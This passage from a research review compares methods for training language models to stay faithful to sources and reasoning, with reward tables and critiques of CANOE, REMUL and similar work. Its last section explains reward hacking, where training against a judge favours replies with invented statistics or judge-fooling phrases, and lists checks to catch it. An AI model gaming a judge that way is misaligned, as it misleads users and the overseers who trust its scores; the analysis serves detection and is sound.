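Chen and colleagues also replaced all the search results with results for unrelated questions. They report that accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the full system and by only 5.2 for the agent rewarded for correct answers. However, their accuracies for normal search results are identical to the averages over the full exam benchmarks, while the replacement test used a sample of 800 questions. They therefore seem to have calculated the drops from different sets of questions.

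A sounder comparison is between the two agents on the same 800 questions when their searches return irrelevant results. The full system got 58.5% right and the other agent 69.4%, although their normal accuracy is almost the same, so the full system evidently depends more on what its searches return. Some of the difference could come from declining to answer, which would still be a response to the evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce only that the evidence supports the answer, not that it influenced the answer.

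### When added rewards interfere

Adding rewards can also make a model worse at both goals. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this with REMUL, their method for making a model's written reasoning more faithful, in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. They use "faithful" in the interpretability sense, meaning that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, whether or not it agrees with a source.

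REMUL cuts off a model's reasoning partway and has three other models continue it. The first model earns a reward each time one of them reaches its answer, even if that answer is wrong. To measure faithfulness, Sivakumaran and colleagues put a hint in the question and looked at cases where it changed the model's answer. The table gives the share of those cases in which Qwen3-14B credited the hint, along with its accuracy, both averaged over four reasoning tests.

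| Training | Accuracy | Credited the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Faithfulness reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both rewards added | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| REMUL, trained separately | 53.0% | 68.4% |

When the faithfulness and correctness rewards were added together, the correctness reward stalled during training, and the finished model did worse than the untrained one on both measures. Training for each goal separately worked much better. Sivakumaran and colleagues first used reinforcement learning for faithfulness, then supervised training on the answers but not the reasoning text.

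They conclude that the two signals conflict, but the weights may be part of the explanation. The researchers describe the rewards as equal, but each of the three other models continues the reasoning from three cut-off points. Under the published formula, agreement can therefore earn up to 9 points, while a correct answer can earn only 3. This imbalance could explain why correctness stalled, but not why the model also credited hints less often.

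*GRACE* reports a more encouraging result for reasoning over a supplied text. Rewarding only task performance made a small Qwen3 model's reasoning steps less faithful to the text. Their faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6 with a Qwen judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 with a Gemma judge. Adding a reward for the faithfulness of each step improved both faithfulness and task performance. Developers still have to test each combination of rewards.

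### Training without a faithfulness judge

CANOE, a training method from Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, gets its rewards from simple rules instead of a judge. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 questions and passages from facts in a public database, and half of the passages contain altered facts. The model being trained writes some reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It can earn three points:

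- one if the short answer matches the known answer
- one if the model can find the known answer when it gets its own long answer in place of the passage
- one for following the format

The long answer matters because when Si and colleagues rewarded short answers alone, the model learned to copy fragments of the source even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o rated that model's writing 23.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for the full method. Copied fragments, like refusals, can be faithful without being useful. Si and colleagues didn't report a faithfulness score for them because the metric isn't meaningful for copied text.

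The full method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ConFiQA from 58% to 81% and the share of its news summaries that MiniCheck accepted from 64% to 74%. The reward did not use MiniCheck, so the higher share is fairly good evidence that the model's longer texts also became more faithful.

A long answer that contains the right fact and an invented one can still earn full marks, because the rule checks only whether the right fact can be recovered. Every training passage also contains an answer, and none of the short-answer tests gives credit for declining. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such training could make a model answer when it shouldn't. Half the passages have also been altered, and on those the model earns its reward by repeating false statements without comment.

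*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with a judge's score for how well the context supports each answer. It reports slightly lower average accuracy than with the correctness reward alone, but better results on FaithEval's false passages, which the training didn't include. Because FaithEval has known answers, this improvement can be measured without the judge used for the reward.

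The evidence is weaker when the same judge is used for both training and evaluation. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), a Qwen3 model scores the reasoning of smaller Qwen2.5 models during training and also judges their faithfulness in the final evaluation. The paper usefully compares the judge with human annotations, but training models on a judge's scores can make the judge less accurate than it was when people checked it.

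### Training against a judge

Every judge accepts some unsupported text. In ordinary use, these errors are mostly accidental, because the model that wrote the text was not trained to satisfy the judge. But in reinforcement learning, an unsupported reply that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a supported one, so training makes both more common.

When rewards are combined, an unsupported reply can score higher than an honest one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.80 for refutation, 0.95 for politeness and 0.85 for faithfulness, or 2.60 in total. Another reply invents a striking statistic and ends with a phrase that misleads the judge, so it gets the same scores for politeness and faithfulness but 0.95 for refutation, or 2.75 in total. Both pass a gate at 0.5, and training favours the reply with the invented statistic. The judge's average score may keep rising while the replies get worse.

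Ramprasad and Wallace had to search for the stock phrases that fooled their classifiers, but training can find such phrases automatically, because it samples thousands of wordings from the model and reinforces the ones that score higher.

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark, or on the model's outputs before training, therefore says little about its accuracy afterwards. Several checks could expose the problem:

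- **A held-out judge.** Developers can save outputs from several points in training and score them with a judge that had no part in the reward, preferably from a different developer. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's scores stall or fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge.
- **Human labels on new outputs.** People need to label replies from the trained model, including many that the training judge scored highly. Labels on older replies can't reveal errors that the model has since learned to make.
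- **Planted errors.** If someone changes a number or reverses a finding in one of the trained model's replies, the training judge's score should drop sharply. If it barely moves, something else in the reply is keeping it high.
- **Known answers.** Passages with altered or missing facts test whether the model follows its source without needing a judge at all.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether their trained agent had learned tricks such as writing vaguely or copying its sources. It was no vaguer than the agent rewarded only for correct answers, using 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence compared with 2.1, and it copied only slightly more wording from its sources than it had before reinforcement learning. Such checks are easy to run, but they find only the tricks that researchers think to look for.

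A held-out judge can also miss a flaw in a rule it shares with the training classifier. GPT-5.5 and the training classifier both counted a claim as supported if at least one cited result supported it. If the agent cited a trial for "Pain fell in 80% of the patients who took the drug" and left out the placebo group, both would accept the claim, and training would not discourage the omission.
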